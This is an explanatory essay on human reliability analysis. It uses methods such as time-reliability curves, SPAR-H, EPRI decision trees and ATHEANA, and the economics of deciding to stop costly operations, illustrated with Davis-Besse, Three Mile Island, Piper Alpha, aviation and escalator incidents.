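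Training that makes crews more alike reduces *σ*, which lowers the failure probability when there is plenty of time but raises it when time is short. With 10 minutes available, cutting *σ* from 0.7 to 0.4 lowers the failure probability from 0.16 to 0.04. With 2.5 minutes available, the same change raises it from 0.84 to 0.96, because only unusually fast crews succeed and there are now fewer of them.

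A faster typical crew or more time does help. An alarm that sounds 5 minutes earlier gives the crew 8 minutes instead of 3 and lowers the probability of failing to shut down in time from 0.77 to 0.25. Replacing a series of valve movements with a button has a similar effect because it shortens the action. If neither is possible, the shutdown has to be automatic. When only seconds are available, as in aircraft and automated trading, a person can do very little unless the response is already drilled.

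SPAR-H treats short windows in a way that can hide the problem. The worksheets in Kelly and Boring have these categories for the time available for diagnosis:

| Time available | Probability of failure, other conditions normal |
|---|---|
| Inadequate | 1 |
| Barely adequate (about two thirds of nominal time) | 0.1 |
| Nominal | 0.01 |
| Extra (one to two times nominal, and over 30 minutes) | 0.001 |
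| Expansive (over twice nominal, and over 30 minutes) | 0.0001 |

If nominal time means the time a typical crew needs, a crew that typically takes 5 minutes and has about 3 would probably count as having barely adequate time. Its chance of failure would be 0.1 under SPAR-H and 0.77 on the lognormal curve. If an analyst called the time inadequate instead, the SPAR-H figure would be 1, so the choice of label changes the result tenfold in the region where the answer matters most. For longer windows, the 30-minute condition is a sensible safeguard because it stops an analyst from greatly lowering the estimated chance of failure when the window is long only in comparison with a very quick task.

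### When the crew has the wrong idea

All these curves keep falling as time goes on, which is reasonable if a crew that hasn't responded is still looking for the answer, but wrong if it has already made a mistaken diagnosis. Such a crew may have acted promptly on its diagnosis and may take each new instrument reading as confirmation. Another hour with the same instruments, procedure and people might not correct the mistake.

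The measurements behind HCR/ORE can't correct for this because, as Dawson explains, they leave out the crews that misdiagnosed the situation. The fitted curve describes how long crews took when they were on the right track. In reality the probability should level off at some minimum, equal to the chance that a crew gets the diagnosis wrong and never recovers. If *q* is that chance, a simple correction is

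$$P_{\text{total}} = q + (1-q)\,P$$

The table uses the same median and spread as before and assumes, for illustration only, that 2% of crews are stuck on a wrong diagnosis.

| Time available (minutes) | Fitted curve | With 2% of crews stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 60 | 0.0002 | 0.020 |

At 10 minutes the stuck crews barely affect the estimate, and Dawson considers the method quite good for short times. At 60 minutes the fitted curve underestimates the chance of failure by a factor of about 100. The error is largest in slow accidents with hours to spare, where analysts are most likely to feel reassured.

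Time-reliability curves also leave out errors of commission, such as when a crew that has misread the situation switches off something the plant needs. The curves describe only the time until the correct response. Kelly and Boring say that time-reliability methods are not a way to discover such errors.

### Cause-based decision trees

EPRI's answer was a second method, cause-based decision trees, in which the analyst looks for reasons why a crew might never respond correctly. There are eight trees. Four deal with the information reaching the crew and four with the crew's use of its procedure. In each tree the analyst answers a few questions about the plant and arrives at a probability. These are the highest values in seven of them:

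| What goes wrong | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| The information isn't available in the control room | 0.5 |
| It is available, but nobody attends to it | 0.03 |
| Someone misreads or miscommunicates it | 0.007 |
| It is misleading | 1.0 |
| The crew skips the relevant step in the procedure | 0.1 |
| The crew misinterprets the instruction | 0.06 |
| The crew misinterprets the logic of a decision, such as a mix of "and" and "or" | 0.049 |

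The tree for misleading information comes closest to the problem of a wrong belief. Suppose a procedure tells operators to look for high radiation in a steam line, but the line has been closed off, so the indicator reads normal and shows no obvious sign of failure. If the procedure warns that this can happen, the failure probability is 0.003. Without a warning, it is 0.01 if the crew has trained on this situation, and 0.1 if the crew has only the general knowledge that any licensed operator should have. If even general knowledge wouldn't help, it is 1.0. On this last case, the guidance is strict that analysts shouldn't assume busy operators will work out from first principles why one instrument is behaving oddly.

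The analyst multiplies the probability from each tree by the chance that nobody catches the error, and adds up the results:

$$P = \sum_j p_j \, r_j$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability of failure from cause *j*, and *r<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the crew doesn't recover from it. The time available affects only *r<sub>j</sub>*. A longer window helps if somebody new arrives during it, such as an extra crew member or the next shift. To avoid overestimating the chance of recovery, the analyst normally takes credit for only one such recovery per cause.

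In the steam-line case, the failure probability is 0.05 with only general training and a 50% chance that a newcomer also misses the problem. The fitted time-reliability curve would give 0.0002 for a 60-minute window. Dawson describes it as good practice to use both methods and keep the higher reasonable result, so the analyst would report 0.05. A plant could lower that probability by adding a warning to the procedure, an improvement that an analyst using only the time-reliability curve would not have found.

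The trees are an improvement, but their numbers are not much better founded than the ones they replace. Most come from THERP, with some changes after the simulator experiments. The analyst must still decide which branch fits. Kohlhepp (2005), in *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments*, surveyed specialists who used EPRI's software and identified thirteen areas where they had to rely on judgement, including the timing information and the choice of method. The software is meant to give consistent results, but two careful analysts could still disagree about whether an action belongs on the curve or in the trees.

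Another approach is to simulate the crew. The computer model ADS-IDAC, which Boring and colleagues describe, has three styles of decision-making. "Hamlet" crews keep looking for confirmation long after most people would have acted, "Vagabond" crews jump from one diagnosis to another, and "Garden Path" crews stick to a diagnosis despite evidence against it. In the model, searching for more information doesn't always speed up diagnosis, which seems realistic. The model's time distributions were first based on expert judgement, though its developers later calibrated the model against simulator data. Every step of every procedure has to be coded by hand.

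The eighth decision tree covers a crew that understands the procedure and deliberately doesn't follow it. The analyst considers whether the crew believes in the instruction, whether following it would do damage, whether there is an obvious alternative, and whether the company insists on literal compliance. These questions come close to describing the reluctance of a crew that knows it should shut down. Dawson notes that analysts rarely use this tree in practice.

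## Deciding to stop when stopping is costly

A crew can notice a danger, understand it, and still put off the shutdown. Stopping may lose a day's or a month's production, and the danger may pass by itself. Waiting isn't always a mistake, so an analyst needs a rule for when a person should stop before counting such delays as errors.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and *C* the cost of a needless stop. *L* is the net loss that a timely stop avoids, meaning the damage an accident would do minus whatever damage and cost remain even if someone stops in time. An operator who stops has a 1 − *p* chance of wasting *C*. An operator who carries on has a *p* chance of losing *L*. On average, stopping is better when

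$$pL > (1-p)C$$

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If a needless shutdown costs $1 million and a timely one avoids a net loss of $99 million, stopping is the better choice whenever the probability of a real emergency is above 1%. An operator who is 95% sure that nothing is wrong should still stop.

With a threshold this low, most stops will be needless even if the alarm is good. Suppose the danger arises on 1 shift in 1,000, and the alarm sounds on 99% of dangerous shifts and 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 shifts, it will sound 99 times when there is danger and 999 times when there is none, so about 9% of alarms will be genuine. That is nine times the threshold, so the operator should stop every time, even though about ten of every eleven stops will prove unnecessary. After those ten, the operator may well conclude that the alarm is useless, and a manager who counts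 spurious trips may agree.

*C* isn't always just money, because a needless stop can also hurt people. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a running chemical process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. This is one reason chemical plants shut down in a fixed sequence.

Making the stop cheaper lowers the threshold. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) recommends interventions that interrupt an automated process and let it resume, unlike an emergency stop, which ends it. For instance, a driver might halt an automatic parking manoeuvre while small children walk past. If a pause cost $10,000 instead of $1 million and prevented the same accident, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from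 1% to about 0.01%. Not every system can pause, however. A reactor that has tripped may take hours to restart, and an aircraft can't pause its landing.

### When someone else bears the loss

The threshold assumes that the person deciding gives full weight to both costs. If that person bears a share *a* of the cost of a needless stop and a share *b* of the loss from an accident, their own threshold is

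$$\frac{aC}{aC+bL}$$

These are some values for the same $1 million and $99 million:

| Share of *C* borne | Share of *L* borne | Probability of danger at which the person stops |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1% |
| All | 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | All | 0.01% |

If a person bears the same share of the cost of lost production and the cost of an accident, the threshold stays at 1%, however small that share is. A manager who answers for lost production but would bear only a hundredth of the accident's cost waits until the probability of danger reaches 50%. The same could happen at a company whose AI system would mostly hurt other people if it failed. In the last row, someone who would be blamed for an accident but pays almost nothing for lost production stops far too readily.

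The shares can include blame and fear as well as money. Swain and Guttmann's handbook describes staff who loosened equipment settings after managers had punished them for unnecessary shutdowns. They were responding to a high personal *C*. An operator standing next to the vessel bears a large part of *L*, so should be quicker to stop if they believe the danger is real.

On 6 July 1988, at about 10 p.m., an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil ashore through a pipeline system they shared with Piper Alpha. Their crews could have stopped production, but they were miles from the people in danger. Both platforms kept producing after their crews learned of the fire, and Claymore continued for about an hour. According to Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported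 in 1990, the continued production kept up the pressure in the shared line, and oil flowing back to Piper Alpha helped feed the fire.

A shutdown would have cost Claymore and Tartan some production, while nearly all the benefit would have gone to people on Piper Alpha. It is harder to say how much the cost influenced the two managers. They had lost contact with Piper Alpha and didn't know how bad the damage was, and Cullen found them poorly prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. But with so many lives at risk, even a small chance that their oil was reaching the fire was enough to justify the lost production.

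### Davis-Besse, 1985

Early on 9 June 1985, the crew of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio faced a costly decision about their own plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs it almost minute by minute. The reactor had already tripped when the crew lost every supply of water to its two steam generators. A reactor goes on producing heat after a trip, and the plant normally removes that heat by boiling water in the steam generators.

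One of the two main feedwater pumps stopped at 1:35 a.m., and the reactor tripped 30 seconds later. Valves in the steam lines then closed when they shouldn't have, and the second main pump, which ran on steam, slowed down. An operator tried to start the auxiliary feedwater system a little early but pressed the wrong two buttons on a back panel, which cut the system off from both steam generators. The shift supervisor corrected this about a minute later. By then both auxiliary pumps had tripped for running too fast, and two valves that should have reopened stayed shut. By 1:44 the crew had tried everything they could from the control room. Equipment operators ran to the pumps and valves, which were in locked compartments deep in the plant.

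The remaining option was feed-and-bleed, a last-resort way of cooling a reactor by pumping water in and letting hot coolant out through relief valves into the containment building. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's follow-up, *Issue 122*, notes that it is the only method left if those auxiliary valves can't be opened. The crew could start it from the control room, but it would spill radioactive water inside the containment building, and the plant would have to stay shut for days of cleaning.

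The emergency procedure required feed-and-bleed once both steam generators were "dry", which it defined as a pressure below 960 pounds per square inch and falling, or a water level below 8 inches. The next few minutes went like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:48:51 | Both steam generators now count as dry |
| 1:51:30 | A small electric startup pump begins supplying water |
| 1:53:22 | An auxiliary pump delivers a substantial flow |
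| 1:53:25 | The average coolant temperature reaches its peak and starts to fall |

An operator twice suggested feed-and-bleed to the shift supervisor. The operations superintendent told the supervisor by telephone to prepare for it if an auxiliary pump wasn't working within a minute. The supervisor waited and, when asked why, said feed-and-bleed was "a pretty drastic step" they hadn't wanted to take before the procedure required it. The investigators also found that the supervisor expected the auxiliary pumps back at any moment and was reluctant to cause the cleanup and long shutdown that would follow feed-and-bleed.

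Was this a mistake? The simple threshold doesn't quite fit, because the supervisor knew that the danger was real. The choice was between acting now and waiting for a cheaper remedy. Let *g* be the chance that the cheaper remedy arrives during the wait, and *d* the extra chance that the wait makes the last resort come too late. Waiting is better on average if

$$gC > dL$$

If a core melt is 99 times as costly as feed-and-bleed and the pumps have an 80% chance of coming back, waiting makes sense only if it adds less than 0.8 percentage points to the chance of being too late. A more realistic figure for a core melt would lower that limit. The decision therefore depends mostly on how sure the supervisor could be about the time window.

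A 1981 analysis by the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, estimated that if nobody acted, the water would begin to uncover the core about 37 minutes after a complete loss of feedwater. At Davis-Besse, water was flowing again well before that. For crews who waited 30 minutes before acting, every combination that worked in the analysis included the startup pump. Feed-and-bleed alone, which meant opening the relief valve and starting both makeup pumps, only postponed the uncovering of the core to a little over an hour. A crew that held feed-and-bleed in reserve for half an hour, in case the startup pump failed, could therefore have found that feed-and-bleed no longer worked. The analysis was a draft, and it assumed a reactor at full power. Davis-Besse had been at 90% and had kept some feedwater for about five minutes after the trip, so the true margin was probably wider.

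In *Context and human reliability analysis*, Dougherty (1993) defends the crew, arguing that waiting was the best choice in hindsight and that the company later changed its procedure to match what the crew had done. Dougherty also says that the regulator kept the plant shut for 14 months because the crew had broken the procedure. This explanation seems too simple, since the investigators named careless maintenance as the underlying cause of the event.

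The good outcome doesn't settle whether the decision was good, because it depended on luck that the supervisor in the control room couldn't count on. The assistant shift supervisor got the startup pump ready in about 4 minutes, a job that had taken other operators 15 to 20 minutes in walk-throughs. The two equipment operators at the auxiliary pumps couldn't start them, and a more experienced colleague had to open the steam valves with a wrench.

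There is also a dispute about what the crew knew. The investigators concluded that nobody in the control room fully realised that the steam generators were dry. The level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, so 8 inches was hard to read. No recorder showed whether the pressure was falling, and a display built to show such trends was out of order. Dougherty thinks the crew knew but were waiting because the assistant supervisor was almost ready. The supervisor's answer gives the investigators some support, since someone waiting for the point set by the procedure presumably doesn't think it has passed. But a better gauge might have changed little, because the supervisor had already heard the recommendation from two people.

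The investigators expected operators to be reluctant to take a step that could shut the plant for a long time and to explore every alternative first. They wanted procedures for such steps to be especially precise. An earlier accident suggests that the decision depends as much on the available alternatives as on the prospect of a long shutdown. At Rancho Seco, a similar plant in California, a short circuit in 1978 left the crew without readings from the steam generators. According to Dougherty, they began feed-and-bleed within minutes. They could hardly wait for a repair when they had no way to tell whether it had worked.

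### Landings and take-offs

Airlines have tried to replace this kind of weighing with a fixed rule. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up when it reaches a set height, the approach is unstable and the crew must go around, meaning climb away and try again. A 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report by Blajev and Curtis, which Perez cites, found that crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches and continue the rest, despite the written rule and an aircraft capable of going around.

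The 97% figure doesn't show how many pilots made an error. Nearly all unstable approaches end in a normal landing, so *p* is very small. A go-around uses fuel and time, and it carries risks because it is a busy manoeuvre that crews seldom fly. Some pilots may be ignoring a real danger because it has never hurt them before, while others may be judging correctly that their approach is only slightly outside the limits. Still, the low go-around rate shows that a clear, compulsory rule can have little effect on what people decide. According to Perez, the industry has turned to automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

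Pilots sometimes abort a take-off when it would be safer to continue. For each take-off, the crew calculates a decision speed, V1, up to which they can still stop on the runway. Above V1 they usually can't, and if one engine fails, it is safer to take off and come back to land. The Takeoff Safety Training Aid, which the US Federal Aviation Administration and the industry produced in the early 1990s, looked at 74 rejected take-offs in which the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. More than half of the crews had started to stop above V1. Only about a quarter of the cases involved any loss of engine thrust.

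*L* usually becomes negative once the aircraft passes V1, because stopping does more harm than continuing. No probability of an engine fault then justifies stopping, unless the aircraft can't fly. A pilot who hears a loud bang has perhaps a second or two to remember this, and braking may feel cautious. The 74 cases include only rejected take-offs that ended badly, so they can't show how often pilots reject take-offs needlessly. Most rejected take-offs happen at low speed and do no harm.

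### A stop button that nobody pressed

Some failures to stop a machine have little to do with the harm or delay that stopping would cause. An escalator, for example, has a red stop button at the top and bottom that anyone may press. A needless stop delays people slightly, although Perez notes that an abrupt one can make riders fall.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His clothing caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button nearby. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people passed him before a passer-by called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at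 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

A stop would have caused so little inconvenience that even a faint suspicion of danger justified one, so reluctance to inconvenience people is a poor explanation. Some riders may not have understood what they were seeing, and others may have assumed that someone else would deal with it. Two people briefly pulled at McCluskey before moving on. They evidently saw that he needed help, so perhaps they didn't think of the button.

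The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then launched a publicity campaign about the buttons. In its statement in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, the agency reminded people that anyone can press one in an emergency. On 31 July the same escalator trapped a second rider by her clothing. This time the person ahead of her pressed the button, and the rider escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Axios (2026) also reports that a bystander stopped the escalator. Perez said this took about two minutes.

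The campaign may have helped, but two events are weak evidence. In the second incident, a person happened to be just in front of the rider who fell. Many people had also learned about the buttons from news coverage of McCluskey's death and from sources other than the MBTA. In June, for example, the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) had advised riders at a nearby station to look for the stop buttons as they approach an escalator.

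Publicizing stop buttons can also lead to more needless stops. In the 1980s, Washington's transit authority avoided drawing attention to the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and cause falls. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. The worry was reasonable, but avoiding attention was probably the wrong choice, because a prank stop usually causes a stumble, while failing to stop an escalator in an emergency can kill someone.

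### How the methods represent reluctance

An HRA analyst can model reluctance in two main ways, as something that slows the crew down or as a separate way for the decision to fail.

Dougherty and a colleague, Joseph Fragola, took the first approach in the 1980s, with separate time-reliability curves for crews who hesitate and crews who don't. Dougherty later defined hesitancy as getting stuck because goals compete or because every option is undesirable. In the previous section's lognormal example, a crew with 20 minutes available had a 0.024 chance of responding too late. If hesitation doubles its median response time to 10 minutes, that chance rises to 0.16. (The doubling is only an illustration.)

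A slower curve still falls towards zero as the time available grows. That fits a crew who need a few minutes to accept an unpleasant decision, but not a crew who will keep waiting as long as someone in the pump room says the repair is nearly done. Dougherty later criticised the general practice of adjusting such curves to fit different kinds of behaviour as notoriously unstable.

The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method takes the second approach. It calculates one probability that the crew runs out of time, *P<sub>t</sub>*, and another that the crew fails for some other reason even with enough time, *P<sub>c</sub>*. The total is

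$$\text{HEP} = 1-(1-P_t)(1-P_c)$$

The method divides an action into five parts, from detection to coordination between teams, and *P<sub>c</sub>* for a single critical task combines their failure probabilities in the same way. The analyst sets each probability from a list of conditions that make that part harder. For decisionmaking, the list includes conflicting goals, such as a crew's reluctance to take the correct step when another option still looks workable, which closely describes the Davis-Besse supervisor's situation.

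A feed-and-bleed decision with made-up values shows the effect on the result. *P<sub>t</sub>* is 0.024, as in the curve above. The crew fails to understand the situation 1% of the time, and fails at detection, execution and coordination 0.1% of the time each. If the goals don't conflict and the decision fails 1% of the time, the total failure probability is 0.046. If conflicting goals raise the decision's failure probability to 10%, the total is 0.13. Reluctance then accounts for most of the risk, and giving the crew unlimited time would lower the total only to 0.11. In the slower curve, more time would remove nearly all of the risk. The two approaches can therefore lead a plant to spend money on different improvements.

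Older analyses often left out the decision. Dougherty describes a risk assessment of Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant of the same type as Three Mile Island, that attributed most failures to start feed-and-bleed to misdiagnosis. Dougherty disagrees, because operators check for a loss of cooling after every trip and could hardly miss it. Dougherty thinks the difficulty comes later, when the crew has to avoid a core melt but still hopes to avoid a long shutdown. The argument is convincing for a loss of feedwater alone, but less so if the instruments have also failed.

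Reluctance is hard to quantify. Dougherty reports that crews hesitated over feed-and-bleed in early simulator runs with the new emergency procedures, and that the hesitation later seemed to disappear. Training may have changed their minds. But crews in a simulator have no plant to clean up afterwards, and Dougherty remarks that operators never fail an NRC examination for being too cautious. *C* is therefore close to zero in a simulator, so a prompt decision there is weak evidence that crews would decide promptly in a real plant. Later feed-and-bleed experiments, discussed in the section on how well predictions match real crews, have the same weakness.

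### Settling authority in advance

A person who is unsure of their authority has one more reason to wait. Calling a manager takes time, and the manager knows less about what is happening. Confusion over who was in charge also delayed the response on Deepwater Horizon in 2010.

California adopted a safety standard for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, and it took effect in October 2017. As Perez describes it, an employer must let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and must let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one without a manager's approval. Federal law is weaker. It assigns emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators", but an ordinary worker who sees the hazard can only refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, which gets that worker out of danger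 but leaves the unit running.

The California rule still separates the person who recommends a shutdown from the person who decides on it. This makes sense in a refinery, where a badly timed shutdown can cause an accident. It also means that the person in charge can hear an employee's warning and wait, as happened with the operator's advice at Davis-Besse.

Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the person who saw a danger decided that an approaching train should stop. Drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others had to carry detonators, small explosive charges that they could clip to the rail as a warning. A driver whose train set one off had to stop, and had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The driver had no discretion to weigh the warning against the timetable.

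If anyone may stop the system, some people will do so for fun. One British train operator, Greater Anglia, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. In Britain, the usual penalty for using an emergency system "without reasonable cause" is a fine. That wording penalizes pranks without penalizing honest mistakes. An employer who disciplines operators for every spurious trip penalizes honest mistakes too, and will probably get fewer stops of both kinds.

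People with the authority to act don't always use it, but the rest of the decision can also be made in advance. Engineers can work out the latest safe moment for a last resort while nobody is under pressure, and write it into the procedure as a deadline in minutes. The superintendent at Davis-Besse came close to this by allowing one more minute, but he told the supervisor only to prepare for it. A firm deadline would have let the crew keep trying to restore the pumps while fixing when they had to give up.

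## Turning off protection that has already started

On 28 March 1979, emergency cooling started automatically at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators reduced the flow because they believed the reactor had too much water. It was actually losing water, and the core overheated. Reducing the flow was an error of commission, which most HRA methods predict poorly.

### What happened at Three Mile Island

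Just after 4 a.m., the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The generators then removed less heat from the reactor's cooling circuit, so the pressure in the circuit rose. A relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the pressure steady. The reactor tripped, the pressure fell, and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

A light on the control panel showed that the electrical signal to the valve had changed. It didn't show the valve's actual position, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The rest of the accident went roughly like this:

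| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 2 minutes | High-pressure injection starts automatically and pumps in about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| 4½ minutes | The operators stop one injection pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor begins to boil |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The operators close a backup valve, which ends the leak |
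| 3 hours 20 minutes | They restart full injection, but only for 18 minutes |

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut the injection, even with the valve stuck open.

There were plenty of signs of a leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and under one emergency procedure, 200°F was evidence of an open valve. But that pipe had often run close to 200°F because of a slight leak, so the shift supervisor put the reading down to heat left over from the valve's first opening. Water was also collecting in the bottom of the containment building. More than 100 alarms had gone off, the operators could not silence the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind.

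### Why the level rose while water escaped

The operators had no gauge for the water in the reactor itself, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer. That works as long as the rest of the circuit is full. Let *W* be the volume of water in the whole system, *V* the fixed volume of the circuit outside the pressurizer, and *S* the volume of any steam in that part of the circuit. Then

$$\text{water in the pressurizer} = W - (V - S)$$

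If *S* is zero, a leak lowers the level. But reactor water is far above its ordinary boiling point and stays liquid only under pressure. A leak of steam from the top of the pressurizer lowers that pressure until water boils around the core, and the new steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. If 100 cubic feet of water escapes while 150 cubic feet of steam forms, the level rises as if someone had added 50 cubic feet of water.

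In the first few minutes, the level rose because the injection pumps were adding more water than the valve let out and because the water was expanding as it warmed. The water was warming because closed valves had cut off the steam generators' emergency supply. The operators reduced the injection about a minute before the boiling began. The boiling then kept the level high, which seemed to confirm that they had done the right thing.

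The operators were worried about "going solid", which means filling the whole system with water and losing the steam cushion. Without the cushion, the pressure is hard to control and can damage the equipment. According to the NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective*, the procedures set a limit of 400 inches for the pressurizer level. The level had reached 363 inches and was still rising when the operators cut the flow. They had also come from the Navy's nuclear programme, where going solid is a major concern.

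The panel also displayed the pressure and temperature, which together meant that the water was boiling. But an operator had to work that out, because no instrument showed it directly.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the crew cut the injection. There was no serious harm, because the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% power, which left little heat to remove.

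Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* what Babcock & Wilcox did with the warning. On 1 November 1977 an engineer named Kelly pointed out the crew's mistake in a memo and suggested better guidelines, but only asked colleagues for their thoughts. Kelly didn't mention that the level had risen because the water was boiling. Nine days later another engineer, Walters, replied that the operators had responded correctly, given their training. Walters and the company's training department both assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak.

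Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power company, raised similar concerns. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, none of these warnings reached the companies running the reactors. Apparently nobody was responsible for making sure that operators heard them.

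### Error or obedience?

Derivan accepts that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the injection pumps alone, but he denies that cutting the flow was their mistake. The manufacturer's rule for controlling injection was right for a leak from the water-filled part of the circuit, where level and pressure fall together. Nobody at the manufacturer had properly analysed a leak from the steam at the top of the pressurizer. Trainees who let the pumps fill the system failed the company's certification exam. Derivan compares the operators to drivers who learn on a faulty simulator to steer the wrong way in a skid and then get blamed for crashing on ice.

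The Kemeny Commission took a position between this view and blaming operator error alone. It agreed that the operators' actions had turned a small incident into a serious accident, but it didn't regard those actions as the fundamental cause. It blamed poor training, confusing procedures, the lost warnings and a badly designed control room, and called an accident of this kind "eventually inevitable".

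This doesn't satisfy Derivan. He accuses both the Kemeny report and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, which reported in January 1980, of using "weasel words" about operator error. He suspects, without offering evidence, that the investigators avoided blaming Babcock & Wilcox because a lawsuit between the company and the plant's owner was coming. He also says that the Kemeny report lists operator error as a fundamental cause, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which wrote it, attributes that view to other investigations and disagrees with it. He has a strong point about the manufacturer, though. If its engineers and trainers expected level and pressure to fall together, it is hard to fault an operator personally for believing the same thing.

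Obedience explains why the crew first cut the flow much better than it explains what they did over the next two hours. During that time they saw a hot drain pipe, water in the containment building and main coolant pumps shaking because they were pumping steam. Derivan's crew, with the same training, found their leak in about 20 minutes.

The two descriptions are compatible in HRA, because "error" does not imply blame. But the probability of the action depends on whether it is a slip or a result of training. A slip of the hand is rare, and a colleague may well catch it. If training produces the action, most crews will do the same thing and the colleague will approve. At Davis-Besse, five licensed operators took part in the decision or went along with it.

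Crews cut the injection in both these events. The statistical method the NRC used for Westinghouse trip systems would give a probability of about 0.83 for two out of two. Two events are too few for a precise figure, but they make 0.01 or 0.001 look very implausible.

### Why these actions are hard to quantify

An analyst working out an HEP for a required action, such as pressing the trip button, can count the opportunities for error. The number of opportunities an operator has to turn off a pump that should stay on is much less clear. There could be one per accident, one per minute, or one each time the level gauge moves.

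The list of possible actions is also endless. An operator can stop the injection, reduce it, block its automatic start or drain the tank that supplies it, and each of these is harmful in some accidents and correct in others. In a stranger case, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the cables, which Swain and Guttmann mention as something nobody could have predicted.

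Even a careful analysis can miss ordinary mistakes of this kind. Mosneron-Dupin, Reer and colleagues (1997), in *Human-centered modeling in human reliability analysis*, point to an example in the THERP handbook. After a large leak, an alarm warns at 30 minutes that a water tank is nearly empty, and the crew has two minutes to switch to another supply. The handbook calculates the chance that they switch too late or not at all, but doesn't cover what would happen if they switched at 20 minutes, or in an accident where they shouldn't switch.

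The person also has little reason to notice the error. Pressing the wrong button may produce an unexpected response on the panel, but somebody who cuts the injection to stop the pressurizer from overfilling sees the flow fall, as intended. Time-reliability curves don't cover such errors.

### ATHEANA: looking for situations that mislead

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with ATHEANA ("A Technique for Human Event Analysis"). It starts from the observation that well-trained crews cause serious accidents when the plant behaves in a way that their training and procedures don't cover, and seldom through random slips. ATHEANA's term for such a situation is "error-forcing context", meaning a combination of plant conditions and performance shaping factors that makes a mistake likely.

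The analyst first describes how an accident would normally unfold and what the crew would expect to see. The next step is to list harmful actions, such as stopping a pump that the plant needs, and the habits or informal rules that might lead to them. The analyst then looks for variations on the accident in which those habits would be dangerous, perhaps because an instrument has failed or two readings move in unexpected directions. Finally, the analyst estimates how often each variation occurs, how likely the crew is to take the wrong action in it, and whether anybody would correct the mistake in time. For one harmful action, the total is

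$$P(\text{action}) = \sum_i P(\text{context}_i) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{context}_i)$$

The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a plant has lost all its feedwater and the crew has to start feed-and-bleed:

| Context | Share of cases | Crew doesn't start feed-and-bleed | Crew starts it but stops too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 90% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
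| Many extra failures and alarms | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The four products add up to a failure probability of about 0.02. Stopping too soon, the error of commission, contributes only 0.0011 of this total, and 92% of that contribution comes from the unusual context. An analyst who considered only the expected context would have put the probability of stopping too soon at 0.0001, about a tenth of the full estimate.

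The method avoids counting opportunities, because the analyst instead estimates how often a situation arises and what fraction of crews would err in it. The list is still open, though, because the analyst has to think of the right situation and the formula doesn't reveal when one is missing.

### Where ATHEANA's numbers come from

Plant records can show how often a valve sticks or an instrument fails, but there is much less data on what crews do next. In its 2000 description of ATHEANA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests a starting probability of 0.5 for the wrong action when it seems entirely right to the crew. For less extreme cases, it prefers the judgement of people who train operators, since they have watched many crews in simulators. If trainers can't help, analysts can use the tables of an older method, HEART.

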